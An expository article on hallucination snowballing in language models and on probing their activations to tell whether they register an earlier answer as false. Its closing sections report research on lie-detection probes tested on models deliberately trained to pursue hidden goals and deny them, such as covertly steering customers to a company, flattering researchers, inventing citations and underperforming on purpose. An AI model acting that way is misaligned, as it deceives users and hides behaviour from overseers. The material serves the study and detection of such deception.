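# Internal signs that a language model registers its earlier answer as false while continuing it

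## How a false answer becomes the basis for later ones

Snowballing is a failure in which a language model's early false statement leads it to make further false statements that it would not otherwise have made. For instance, a model that has wrongly denied that a number is prime may go on to offer factors for it. Asked in a fresh conversation whether those factors divide the number, the same model will often answer that they do not. Because the correct answer was in some sense available to the model, researchers have begun to examine the numbers it computes internally as it writes, to find out whether the falsehood can be detected in them while the model continues from it.

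A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Chat works the same way. An older interface from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took the entire conversation as one string, with a label in front of each speaker's turn and a last label for the assistant, after which the model continued. The newer interface takes a list of messages, but the assistant's own earlier turns are still in it. (Software usually stores intermediate results instead of computing everything afresh for each token. This saves time and does not change what the next token depends on.)

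The model's earlier answers come back to it as input, just as the user's questions do, but the text doesn't record how uncertain the model was about them. Suppose the model gave a wrong number a 55% chance and the right number 45%, and the software drew the wrong one. The conversation now contains only the wrong number. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compares the draw to a lottery whose outcome carries over to every later step.

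Suppose the assistant has written "12 × 15 = 190", when the true product is 180, and the user asks it to double the result. The model builds on the error if it answers 380 and recovers if it answers 360. The answer 380 correctly doubles 190 but is the wrong value for 2 × 12 × 15, which is part of why such errors are hard to spot from the last line alone.

### The experiments of 2023

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect and measured it in the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and in GPT-4. Both models and the results are long out of date, but later work still starts from the puzzle the researchers posed.

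The questions were chosen to make a model commit to an answer before it could have worked it out. Yes/no questions suit this purpose because in English the yes or no usually comes first and the reasons after. The questions also had to require more computation than a model can do for a single token. That amount is bounded, and if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, it is too small to test whether a large number is prime or whether a route exists through a large network.

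There were three sets of 500 questions each. The first asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator from a given state had ever attended a given college, and the correct answer was always no. The third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, and the correct answer was again always no. Because the correct answer is the same throughout each set, a wrong answer commits the model to a claim that anyone can check, whether a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that is not on the list.

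Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 opened its reply with yes or no 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. Many of these answers were wrong, and every wrong answer came with a justification. The researchers extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4, for example, wrongly said that 9791 is not prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 751. When asked separately, it said that 9791 is not divisible by either 13 or 751.

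| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it rejected when asked separately | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.13% | 67.37% | 83.40% | 87.03% |

The abstract reports the averages, 67% and 87%, and they hide a good deal. ChatGPT rejected barely a third of its own false factorisations, so for most of its errors about primes plain ignorance is explanation enough. GPT-4's 92.5% on the same set looks far better, but every number there is prime, so the right reply to each check is "no", and a model with a leaning towards "no" would score well without recognising anything. The flights are the cleanest case. All the information stands in the prompt, the model has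 no fact to be ignorant of, and the check requires it to go back on a "yes". (The 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators is probably a slip, in the count or in the percentage: the paper gives 98 claims out of 153, which makes 64.1%. The average would fall by about a point and a half.)

When Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to reason first by adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, average error rates fell to 9.40% for ChatGPT and 3.87% for GPT-4. The remaining errors were of the same kind as before. GPT-4 made 58 of them, and in 55 it could reject its own false claim when asked separately. In one reply, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then based its route on the nonexistent one. Sampling tokens more randomly made little difference.

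Reasoning before answering has since become common. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's newest flagship models can always think before they reply and adjust how much they think to the question. This should reduce errors that depend on a hasty yes or no, but errors can still compound in longer texts. In the Qwen3 family of open models, Chakrabarti measured how much more likely a claim was to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. The ratio was 1.08 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 in the model with 8 billion. Over the same range, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Larger models made unsupported claims less often, but their chance of making one was proportionally higher after an earlier unsupported claim. The comparison uses only responses that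 contain both kinds of claim, which partly controls for topic difficulty, though difficulty can still vary within a response.

Models still sometimes state a fact correctly when asked about it in isolation but get it wrong when they have to use it elsewhere. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on choosing between two candidate scientists and found that, in one Claude setting, 60.66% of the errors came on questions where the model answered correctly when asked directly about both decisive facts. These errors didn't follow an earlier false answer, so they are related to snowballing but aren't examples of it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) examined snowballing itself, separating models that lacked the fact from models that had it and erred anyway.

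Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's public interface, so all of this evidence comes from the outputs of the two models, not their internal workings. A correct reply in a new session is also a reply to a different text, which does not contain the sentence "No, 9791 is not a prime number". The results fit two accounts equally well, and more questions of this kind will not decide between them. In the first, the model registers internally that the factorisation 13 × 751 is false while writing it, but continues anyway. In the second, the wrong answer in the context changes the computation so much that the model does not register the error at all, and it forms the correct judgement only when asked.

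### Reading a model's internal state

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and the next layer modifies it. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a conversation of 500 tokens yields about 65 million numbers. If the activations contain the information that an answer is false, it lies in a pattern across many of these numbers rather than in any single one.

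To look for such a pattern, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation vector and predicts a label. They collect statements with known labels, run the model on each, record the vector at a chosen layer and token, and fit the probe to these records. Then they test it on statements that it has not seen. The usual choice is logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

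Here **a** is the activation vector, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Training sets **w** and *b*. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so *p* can be read as a probability, such as the probability that the statement is true. For example, suppose the vectors have two entries instead of 4,096, with **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. The activation (1.5, 0.5) then gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so *p* ≈ 0.92, and the activation (0.2, 1.4) gives 0.4 − 1.4 = −1, so *p* ≈ 0.27.

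*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gives the standard reason for using a simple linear probe, which is that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that correspond to nothing interpretable in the model. A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two classes of activation. Even then, success shows only that a probe can extract the information, not that the model uses it. Much of the later dispute depends on whether the model does.

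The weights **w** also define a direction in activation space, and the product **w**·**a** measures how far an activation **a** lies along it, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones. A direction found either way is a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

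Linear probes by Burns and colleagues and by Li and colleagues had suggested that such directions exist, but critics found that these probes could fail on simple statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) then studied the question carefully in *The Geometry of Truth*, which later work builds on. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on plain statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and found the relevant information at the end of the sentence, including its closing punctuation. Probes also transferred between topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers sorted true from false Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

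To check whether their probes were detecting likely wording rather than truth, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on likely and unlikely text, and on some sets of statements these did worse than chance. They also shifted the model's activations along the directions their probes had found, to see whether this changed its verdict on a statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, shifting along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements closed 85% of the gap between false and true statements. The direction found by logistic regression closed only 33%, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. So a probe can classify statements well without finding the direction that most affects the output. All the statements were short and uncontroversial, and all the models came from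 one family. Marks and Tegmark also say that they cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that language models develop a truth direction because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects one can better predict the next. In the news articles they examined, two reported events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. When they trained small models on text with this property, a truth direction appeared. In Llama-3-8B, where a linear classifier told true from false with over 95% accuracy, the probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower when a question followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones.

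If Ravfogel and colleagues are right, an internal mark of falsehood could sometimes make snowballing worse, rather than just fail to prevent it. A model that registers the text so far as unreliable may, for that reason, predict more unreliable text. They worked out this mechanism in a toy model and offer it as one possible route, without assuming that large models must follow it.

### Planting the error and scoring the probe

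Experimenters need many conversations with a known error in a known place, and waiting for a model to make one is slow, so they often write the error themselves. One way is prefill, text placed in the assistant's turn that the model then continues as if it had written it. In the example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the supplied text has the assistant choose green as its favourite colour and breaks off at "because", so Claude has to supply the reasons. Models since Claude 4.6 reject prefill at the end of a conversation, but developers can still supply earlier assistant messages, which could include "12 × 15 = 190". Work on activations mostly needs open models, where the experimenter controls every token. A planted 190 is not quite the same as one the model produced itself, which may reflect a real gap in what it can do.

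The standard score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a probe might rate how likely each of five conversations is to contain an error. It gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three with a wrong product, and 0.5 and 0.2 to the two with a right one. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right conversation, the probe ranks all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes probes easy to compare, but anyone using a probe to raise an alarm still has to choose one.

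If the wrong products in the pairs all came from hard multiplications and the right ones from easy ones, a probe that detected only difficulty would score well. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) guards against this by ranking attempts only against other attempts at the same problem.

An experimenter can test whether the assistant that wrote "12 × 15 = 190" registers the error before doubling the result. The experimenter trains a probe on other sums to detect wrong answers, then applies it to the activations just before the model gives the doubled figure, both in this conversation and in an otherwise identical one that says 180. If the probe scores the two alike, it has found no sign that the model registered the error, and one would expect the model to write 380. If the probe marks the first conversation as wrong and the model still writes 380, the model's use of 190 needs explaining.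 The probe might be detecting a judgement that 12 × 15 is not 190, or only a trace of the low probability the model gave to that number.

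## What it means for a model to register its earlier answer as false

A model that answers 380 after writing "12 × 15 = 190" may have registered the mistake or missed it entirely. Telling the two apart takes a definition that an experiment can fail. A model continues an answer that it registers as false when four conditions hold:

1. The earlier claim is false.
2. The model rejects the claim under neutral questioning.
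3. The activations that the model computes after the claim mark it as false.
4. The model's output nonetheless relies on the claim.

The claim must be false, which excludes cases where a model doubts a correct answer. If the assistant had correctly written 180 and a probe marked that as wrong, the reply 360 would not be a failure. Anyone can check a multiplication, but to check a claim about an obscure engineer, the experimenter needs a good reference work, and a claim that the reference doesn't mention may still be true.

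Neutral questioning means asking about the claim in a context where nothing favours the wrong answer. For the multiplication, an experimenter opens a new conversation and asks whether 12 × 15 is 190. The experimenter should also ask about 180 and vary the wording, in case the model merely tends to answer "no". *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, uses a neutral question three times and then two more questions on related details. The model counts as having a belief only if all the answers agree, and it does not count as lying without one. The questioning must also not change the model's belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?* that a prefill containing part of the answer may do this. For example, starting the model's reply with "The answer is" seems harmless, but "The answer is 18" could influence its belief because it gives the first two digits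 of 180.

The condition on activations is partly about timing. A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so the activations over "12 × 15 =" are the same whether 190 or 180 comes next. They can differ only from the number onwards, so the comparison with a conversation that says 180 has to start there. Activations from the new conversation, where the model rejects 190, don't count.

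Whether a model relied on its earlier answer depends on what it would have written without it. The answer 380 strongly suggests that the model doubled 190, and the experimenter can confirm this by changing 190 to 200 and checking that the answer becomes 400. Longer answers are seldom this easy to test. An assistant that names the wrong inventor and then the wrong city may have taken the city from that inventor's life, or it may be weak on the history of engineering and would have got the city wrong anyway.

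Neither rejection nor marking is enough evidence alone. A model's "no" in a new conversation doesn't show how it treats the claim after asserting it, and a probe that flags the claim may be tracking something other than falsehood. If the probe flags the claim and the model also rejects it when asked, the model has at least made a judgement that the probe could be detecting.

### Ignorance, uncertainty and early warning

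A model that wrongly answers 190 every time it is asked for 12 × 15 fails the rejection condition, and there is no reason to expect a mark of falsehood in its activations. It is hard to establish that a model lacks a fact, though, because a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) therefore sorts errors by whether rephrasing the question helps. If any equivalent question elicits the right answer, the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently; otherwise, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible.

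Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often a model that fails to answer a question has nonetheless stored the fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the answer. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the answer by completing the text or by answering a question about it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them when asked in other ways. Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, though the models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model's internal scoring of answers to a question was perfect, but the model was very unlikely to generate the right answer even once in repeated sampling.

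Being uncertain of an answer is also different from registering it as false. Suppose that in ten new conversations a model answers 180 six times and 190 four times. It hasn't rejected 190, and a probe that detects its uncertainty would flag 180 as readily as 190. A confident wrong answer also doesn't show that the model lacks the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of three open models by whether the model had the relevant knowledge and how certain it was of its wrong answer. To find errors made despite knowledge, they took questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then asked them again in equivalent prompts that led it to answer wrongly. The rate of confident errors of this kind ranged from 9% to 43% across their settings. A model can thus be certain of an answer in response to one prompt and reject it in response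 to another, which is one reason to distinguish probes for uncertainty from probes for error.

A probe can also predict failure before the model has made any error to register. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first step of a model's reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.787. Such a probe might well assign a high risk of failure to a hard multiplication before the assistant writes any number. Its score at that point would be the same whether the assistant went on to write 180 or 190, so it cannot show that the model registers either answer as false.

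### Favouring the right answer and writing the wrong one

The hardest state to keep separate is that of a model that gave the right answer a good chance just before it wrote the wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at the token where a model commits itself to an answer and asked how much probability the correct answer had there. One answer can begin in several ways, so they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of it:

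$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c)=\sum_{v\in S_c}P(v\mid Q,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *Q* is the question, *y* with subscript < *t* is the text the model has written before step *t*, and *S* is the set of first tokens for the answer *c*. In one of the researchers' examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, and together with "St" and other openings, the correct answer has about 0.5. But the most probable token is "Mos", at 0.312, and the researchers always took the most probable token, so the model gave a wrong answer.

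In 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, Yeom and colleagues found that the correct answer had an average mass of 0.92 at the decisive token when the model answered correctly and 0.77 when it answered wrongly. It's hard to conclude from the 0.77 that the model usually favoured the truth and then wrote something else, because an appendix to the same paper reports a conflicting result. Among full-sentence answers from the same model, screened so that each refers clearly to one answer, the wrong ones have almost no mass on the correct answer at any step. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

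The results for short answers are better supported. In nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 16% to 47% of wrong answers came with a probability mass of at least 0.2 on the correct answer, and this share rose with size in both model families. But in about four fifths of these cases, the model's first token belonged to the correct answer and the model went wrong afterwards, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model favoured Smith. The same problem would arise with 12 × 15 in a model that writes numbers one digit at a time. Both 180 and 190 begin with 1, so the measured probability of the correct answer, 180, would include all the probability of the wrong answer, 190. Counting only the cases in which the first token was already wrong reduces the share to between 2.9% and 10.2%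 of all wrong answers.

Even those cases show only what the model computed before it gave the false answer. A model that gives 180 a probability of 45% but writes 190 might then treat 190 as settled, or it might continue to favour 180. The probabilities at the decisive token are the same for these two outcomes, so only activations from later in the conversation could distinguish them.

### Knowing falsehoods

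Researchers who build lie detectors have had to define a similar state. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, wanted to train probes without first settling whether a model intends to deceive, so they defined their target, the knowing falsehood, by belief alone. Take a transcript that ends with an assistant's response, and call everything before that response the context, *C*. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for a model *M* if the response asserts at least one statement *s* for which

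$$\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

holds, meaning that *M*, in that context, believes *s* to be false. Any reasoning that the model writes before the response belongs to the context. The statement need not actually be false. A model that believed 12 × 15 to be 190 and answered 180 would have uttered a knowing falsehood that happened to be true.

Everything then turns on when one may say that a model believes something. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds:

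- Contextual evidence: the context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a calculator that gives 180.
- Neutral elicitation: the context contains a pressure or incentive that should, given the model's training, push it to say the opposite, and with the smallest change that removes the pressure, the model makes the statement with high probability.
- Training: the model does so well on some body of training text that it must have absorbed the statement. Well-known facts fall under this heading.

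In one test of neutral elicitation, they kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten attempts. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another letter.

An earlier assistant turn that reads "12 × 15 = 190" provides no contextual evidence for 180 and is, if anything, evidence for 190. The context provides evidence for the true answer only if the truth appears elsewhere in the conversation, as in the flight problems of Zhang and colleagues, where the prompt lists every flight. Training provides ample evidence about 12 × 15, since any competent model has met such products many times, but little or none about an obscure inventor. Training is also a crude basis for ascribing a belief to the model, because the ascription would hold whatever the conversation contains, and an ordinary slip in arithmetic would then count as a knowing falsehood.

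Neutral elicitation could apply if the earlier answer itself counts as the pressure. The experimenter would either correct 190 to 180, or delete the turn and ask for the doubled product directly, and check whether the model answers 360. If it does, the model seems to have had the right product available and to have answered 380 because of what it had already written. But the earlier answer may have changed what the model believes instead of pressuring it to contradict its belief, and either would produce the same change from 380 to 360.

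Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that this worry arises in practice. They told Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a different model. It was very hard to get Gemini to give up this identity through ordinary questioning, whereas it dropped obviously fictional roles almost as soon as the user told it to stop. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction had changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its claim to be Qwen is better described as honest than as a lie. A belief that a model expresses in one context may not carry over to another.

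For this reason, Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the context where it makes the statement, while some earlier work accepted a belief held in any context. Similarly, the activation condition in the four-condition definition requires evidence from the conversation in which the error occurs, so it isn't enough for the model to reject the answer in a new conversation.

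The two definitions also differ over what the model has to output. If the model replies, "Twice that result is 380," and "that result" refers to the 190 in the conversation, the reply is true, and the model can give it while registering that 190 is the wrong product. A reply such as "2 × 12 × 15 = 380" would be false. A model can therefore build on a claim it registers as false without adding another statement that it registers as false. If the experimenter planted the 190, the model did not generate the original claim either. Smith and colleagues note that a falsehood detector might also respond to such planted text.

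### Building on a fact the model never had

Snowballing does not always mean that a model had the truth and kept to its earlier error anyway. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested that explanation directly, using 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had made the set hard on purpose by collecting its questions adversarially against GPT-4's responses. Sadi and colleagues put the 200 questions to three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. Of the 600 responses, 128 stated a wrong fact and then added at least one claim that built on it. They removed 17 in which the model hedged or refused, leaving 111, of which 72 came from ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest of the three.

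In one item, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The answer is Ichisuke Fujioka, but the model named another engineer, then added an employer and a city where the demonstration took place. The researchers cut the answer off at the wrong name, replaced that name with "Ichisuke Fujioka" and had the model continue. In a separate run, they replaced it with "Shoichi Tanaka", which is plausible but also wrong. They also asked for the answer in a new conversation. They did this for every item, and two annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or did not support.

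With the correct fact inserted, the share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The drop appeared in all three models, including Qwen3.6-27B, which reasons before it answers. GPT-OSS-120B had only 18 answers, so its drop could be due to chance. The median length hardly changed, so shorter continuations don't explain the drop. The models didn't correct themselves in any of the 111 original answers.

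Replacing a model's first error with the correct fact prevented later errors no more often than replacing it with a different falsehood. If the models had known the truth and been trapped by their own first error, the correct fact should have helped far more. Among the 97 items where the model refused neither continuation, 54.6% of answers were free of later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the different falsehood (p = 0.38, so chance could easily produce the difference). The second annotator's scores were similar. A sample of this size can't rule out a modest advantage for the truth, and Qwen3.6-27B showed a hint of one, with later errors in 3 of 14 answers after the correct fact and 7 of 14 after the falsehood. But all the results can be explained without assuming that the models suppressed a truth they knew. When asked afresh, the models gave the right answer on only 2 of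 the 111 items.

Sadi and colleagues leave open two explanations for why both replacements helped. Changing the name may break a chain of elaboration that the original name supported. Or some of the later errors may have been separate inventions, which the model happened to produce less often after a different opening. The second explanation is a serious one because every original answer was chosen for having built on its mistake, so almost any disturbance would probably lower the number of errors. Also, 48.1% of the answers still contained a later error after the correct name, and those errors can't all be blamed on the wrong name.

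If the text names an engineer as the lamp's builder, a language model adds details that fit an engineer, whether or not it has information about who built the lamp. Snowballing requires later false statements to depend on the earlier one, and they can do so even in a model that has no true answer to suppress.

The models may still have had some means of rejecting their errors. Sadi and colleagues asked for the correct name, not whether the name the model had given was right, and a model that can't produce "Fujioka" might still answer "no" to the wrong engineer. Calderon and colleagues found that failure to produce a rare fact doesn't prove that a model hasn't stored it. The 2 out of 111 result is good evidence that the truth was not readily available, but it doesn't test the rejection condition.

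In the items that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023, a model could check most of its false claims by doing a division or looking at the prompt. SimpleQA's questions instead concern long-tail facts, which appear so rarely in training text that a model may never have learned them, and the answer usually can't be worked out from the question. Sadi and colleagues accept that suppressed knowledge may play a part in the earlier experiments, and they propose repeating their own with questions that each model answers correctly in isolation. The earlier evidence also has a gap, because in a new session GPT-4 rejected the claim it had given to support its opening "No", such as a factorisation, but not the "No" itself.

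In the first three rows of the table, the model reliably rejects 190 when asked in a new conversation, but only the first row meets all four conditions.

| Case | Earlier claim is false | Model rejects it under neutral questioning | Later activations mark it as false | Output relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrote 190, a probe separates this from 180, and the model answers 380 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
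| The same, but the model answers 360 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The assistant wrote 190, a probe scores it like 180, and the model answers 380 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Yes |
| The model says 190 whenever asked, and answers 380 | Yes | No | Not expected | Yes |
| The model wavers between 180 and 190 when asked, and answers 380 | Yes | No | Unclear: a probe may detect only the wavering | Yes |
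| A probe predicts failure before the assistant gives any number | No claim yet | No claim yet | No claim yet | No claim yet |
| The model gave 180 a high probability just before writing 190 | Yes | Not tested | Not measured | Not tested |
| GPT-4 denied that 9791 is prime and offered 13 × 751 | Yes | Tested only for the factorisation, which it rejected | Not measured | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong inventor of the arc lamp and added details | Yes | Not tested, but it could not name the right one | Not measured | Uncertain: the details may be separate inventions |

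## Reading a model's verdict on a claim made earlier in the conversation

Suppose the assistant writes "12 × 15 = 190" and answers two unrelated questions before the user asks it to double the product. Measuring whether the model registers 190 as false at that point is hard, because the claim ended many tokens ago. Most truth probes are used in an easier setting, where they read the activations at the last token of a single statement, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan".

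For an earlier claim, the experimenter must choose which token and layer to read and which examples to train the probe on. A bad choice on any of these can make the probe miss a verdict that exists.

Researchers usually read the verdict from the activations at the last token of the text. The standard reason, given by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, is that only those activations can draw on the whole text. But the model uses them mainly to predict what comes next, and after a change of subject, whether an earlier product was correct may not help with that. The verdict could still be stored in the activations at "190", where later tokens can retrieve it. Finding it there would show that the model judged the number when it processed it, but not that the judgment still had any effect several turns later. The most informative token to read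 is therefore the one just before the model writes the doubled figure.

The right layer to probe depends on the kind of claim. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of four open models from 2024, mainly the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. For simple statements about cities, probes were almost perfect from layer 8. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, so they rated "The city of Boston is not in Australia" as false. Probes trained on plain statements handled negated ones correctly only in the middle layers. True and false arithmetic statements separated at much later layers. An experimenter who looked for a verdict on 12 × 15 = 190 at layer 8 would probably find nothing, and that would be weak evidence that the model had missed the mistake.

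The training examples matter because if every text ends with the claim, the probe isn't trained on claims followed by more conversation.

### When the conversation moves on

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested how such a probe performs when the conversation continues. They took 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, some of them negated, and built three kinds of short conversation in which the assistant ends on a true or false statement. They then made three more versions of each kind, for twelve formats in total: one with more talk after the claim, one with a fixed closing phrase, and one with both. The researchers wrote all the conversations in advance, so the model did not generate the falsehoods itself.

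The researchers ran the conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and recorded the last token's activations in layers 12 to 20. They tested each linear probe on a topic left out of its training data, so that it could not benefit from familiar subject matter. For example, a probe tested on cities in one format had trained on every other topic in a different format.

Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations and very poorly to the longer ones, in both models. A probe trained on one of the short conversation formats also failed on all three longer ones. A more elaborate type of truth probe from earlier work failed in the same way as the probes trained on bare statements. The training sets had fewer examples than each activation has numbers, which can lead to overfitting. To check for this, the researchers repeated some of the tests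 using only the 100 main directions of variation in the training data, and reached the same conclusions.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that the small talk drew the last token's attention away from the falsehood, so they ended every training and test conversation with a fixed request to consider whether it contained truths or lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly in every format, though transfer among short conversations became slightly worse. An unrelated closing request, to count the letters in the conversation, helped less than the request about truth but more than no request.

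Counting letters has nothing to do with truth, so part of the original failure must have come from the different endings. The probe was trained on activations at the end of one kind of sentence and applied at the end of another, and giving every text the same last words removed that mismatch. This doesn't explain the extra benefit of asking about truth. That request may bring an existing verdict forward to the last token, or it may cause the model to check the claim for the first time.

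These probes need further work before they can be used as detectors. Before training and testing, the researchers centred the activations, subtracting from each one the average for its format and topic. Suppose longer conversations raise every score by five points. A cut-off set on short conversations would then put nearly all the longer ones on the same side, but subtracting the averages removes the shift, so the tests don't reveal the problem. Someone monitoring a single live conversation has no batch to average over and would need another way to place the cut-off. This matters less for matched experiments. If two conversations differ only in that one contains 190 and the other 180, a shift caused by the format affects both scores equally and cancels out when the experimenter compares them.

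Both models date from 2024, and the falsehoods were simple. Researchers have since appended questions to conversations with far larger models and trained their probes on the replies.

### Asking about the answer and reading the reply

In *Caught in the Act*, the later version of *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and prefill the assistant's reply. "Yes" is true if the earlier answer was honest and false if it was a knowing falsehood, and the reverse holds for "No". This puts the statement to be judged at the very end of the text, where probes work best.

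They score both replies and take the difference. For linear probes at several layers, the score of a transcript *x* is

$$\bar{s}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\Big[\sigma\big(s_\ell(x_{\text{Yes}})\big)-\sigma\big(s_\ell(x_{\text{No}})\big)\Big]$$

where *s* with subscript ℓ is the falsehood score at layer ℓ, σ again maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. For example, after the conversation with 190 a probe might give "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.3, a difference of 0.5. After the one with 180, it might give 0.4 and 0.7, a difference of −0.3. A subject or style that raises both scores by the same amount has no effect on the difference.

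The training data suit claims from earlier turns better than a list of isolated statements does. Of the 163,016 transcripts, about three quarters end with a follow-up question and its answer. In many of them the answer is a stock phrase, such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which is false after a deceptive exchange and true after an honest one. The probe can't tell these apart from the wording of the reply and has to use what came before. Some transcripts also delay the question by one to three unrelated exchanges. (After such a delay, "Did you respond truthfully?" may seem to refer to the latest answer, so a question about 190 ought to name the multiplication.)

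Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the method on transcripts whose text doesn't reveal which answers are lies. They used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Two of them denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. The most flexible probe, a small neural network that takes in six layers and all the tokens of the final question and reply, distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 98.0%.

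Two models with different training produce somewhat different activations for the same text, so a probe could separate them for reasons unrelated to lying. Another test avoids this problem by using a single model. The researchers trained it to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so, but only when one line of its instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer. For free users it had no such goal. They compared its denials about Bird Labs with its honest denials of goals it never had. For enterprise customers, the AUROC was 0.997, and at a threshold with 2% false alarms the probe caught 94% of the lies. For free users, the same probe flagged 2% of the denials about Bird Labs, no more than the false alarm rate. But the AUROC for free users was still 0.745, while a probe that detected only lies would score 0.5. Either the subject of Bird Labs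 raises the score somewhat by itself, or some trace of the goal remains.

| What the model does and denies | Probe: AUROC | Model's own yes/no probabilities: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
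| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Underperforms at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |

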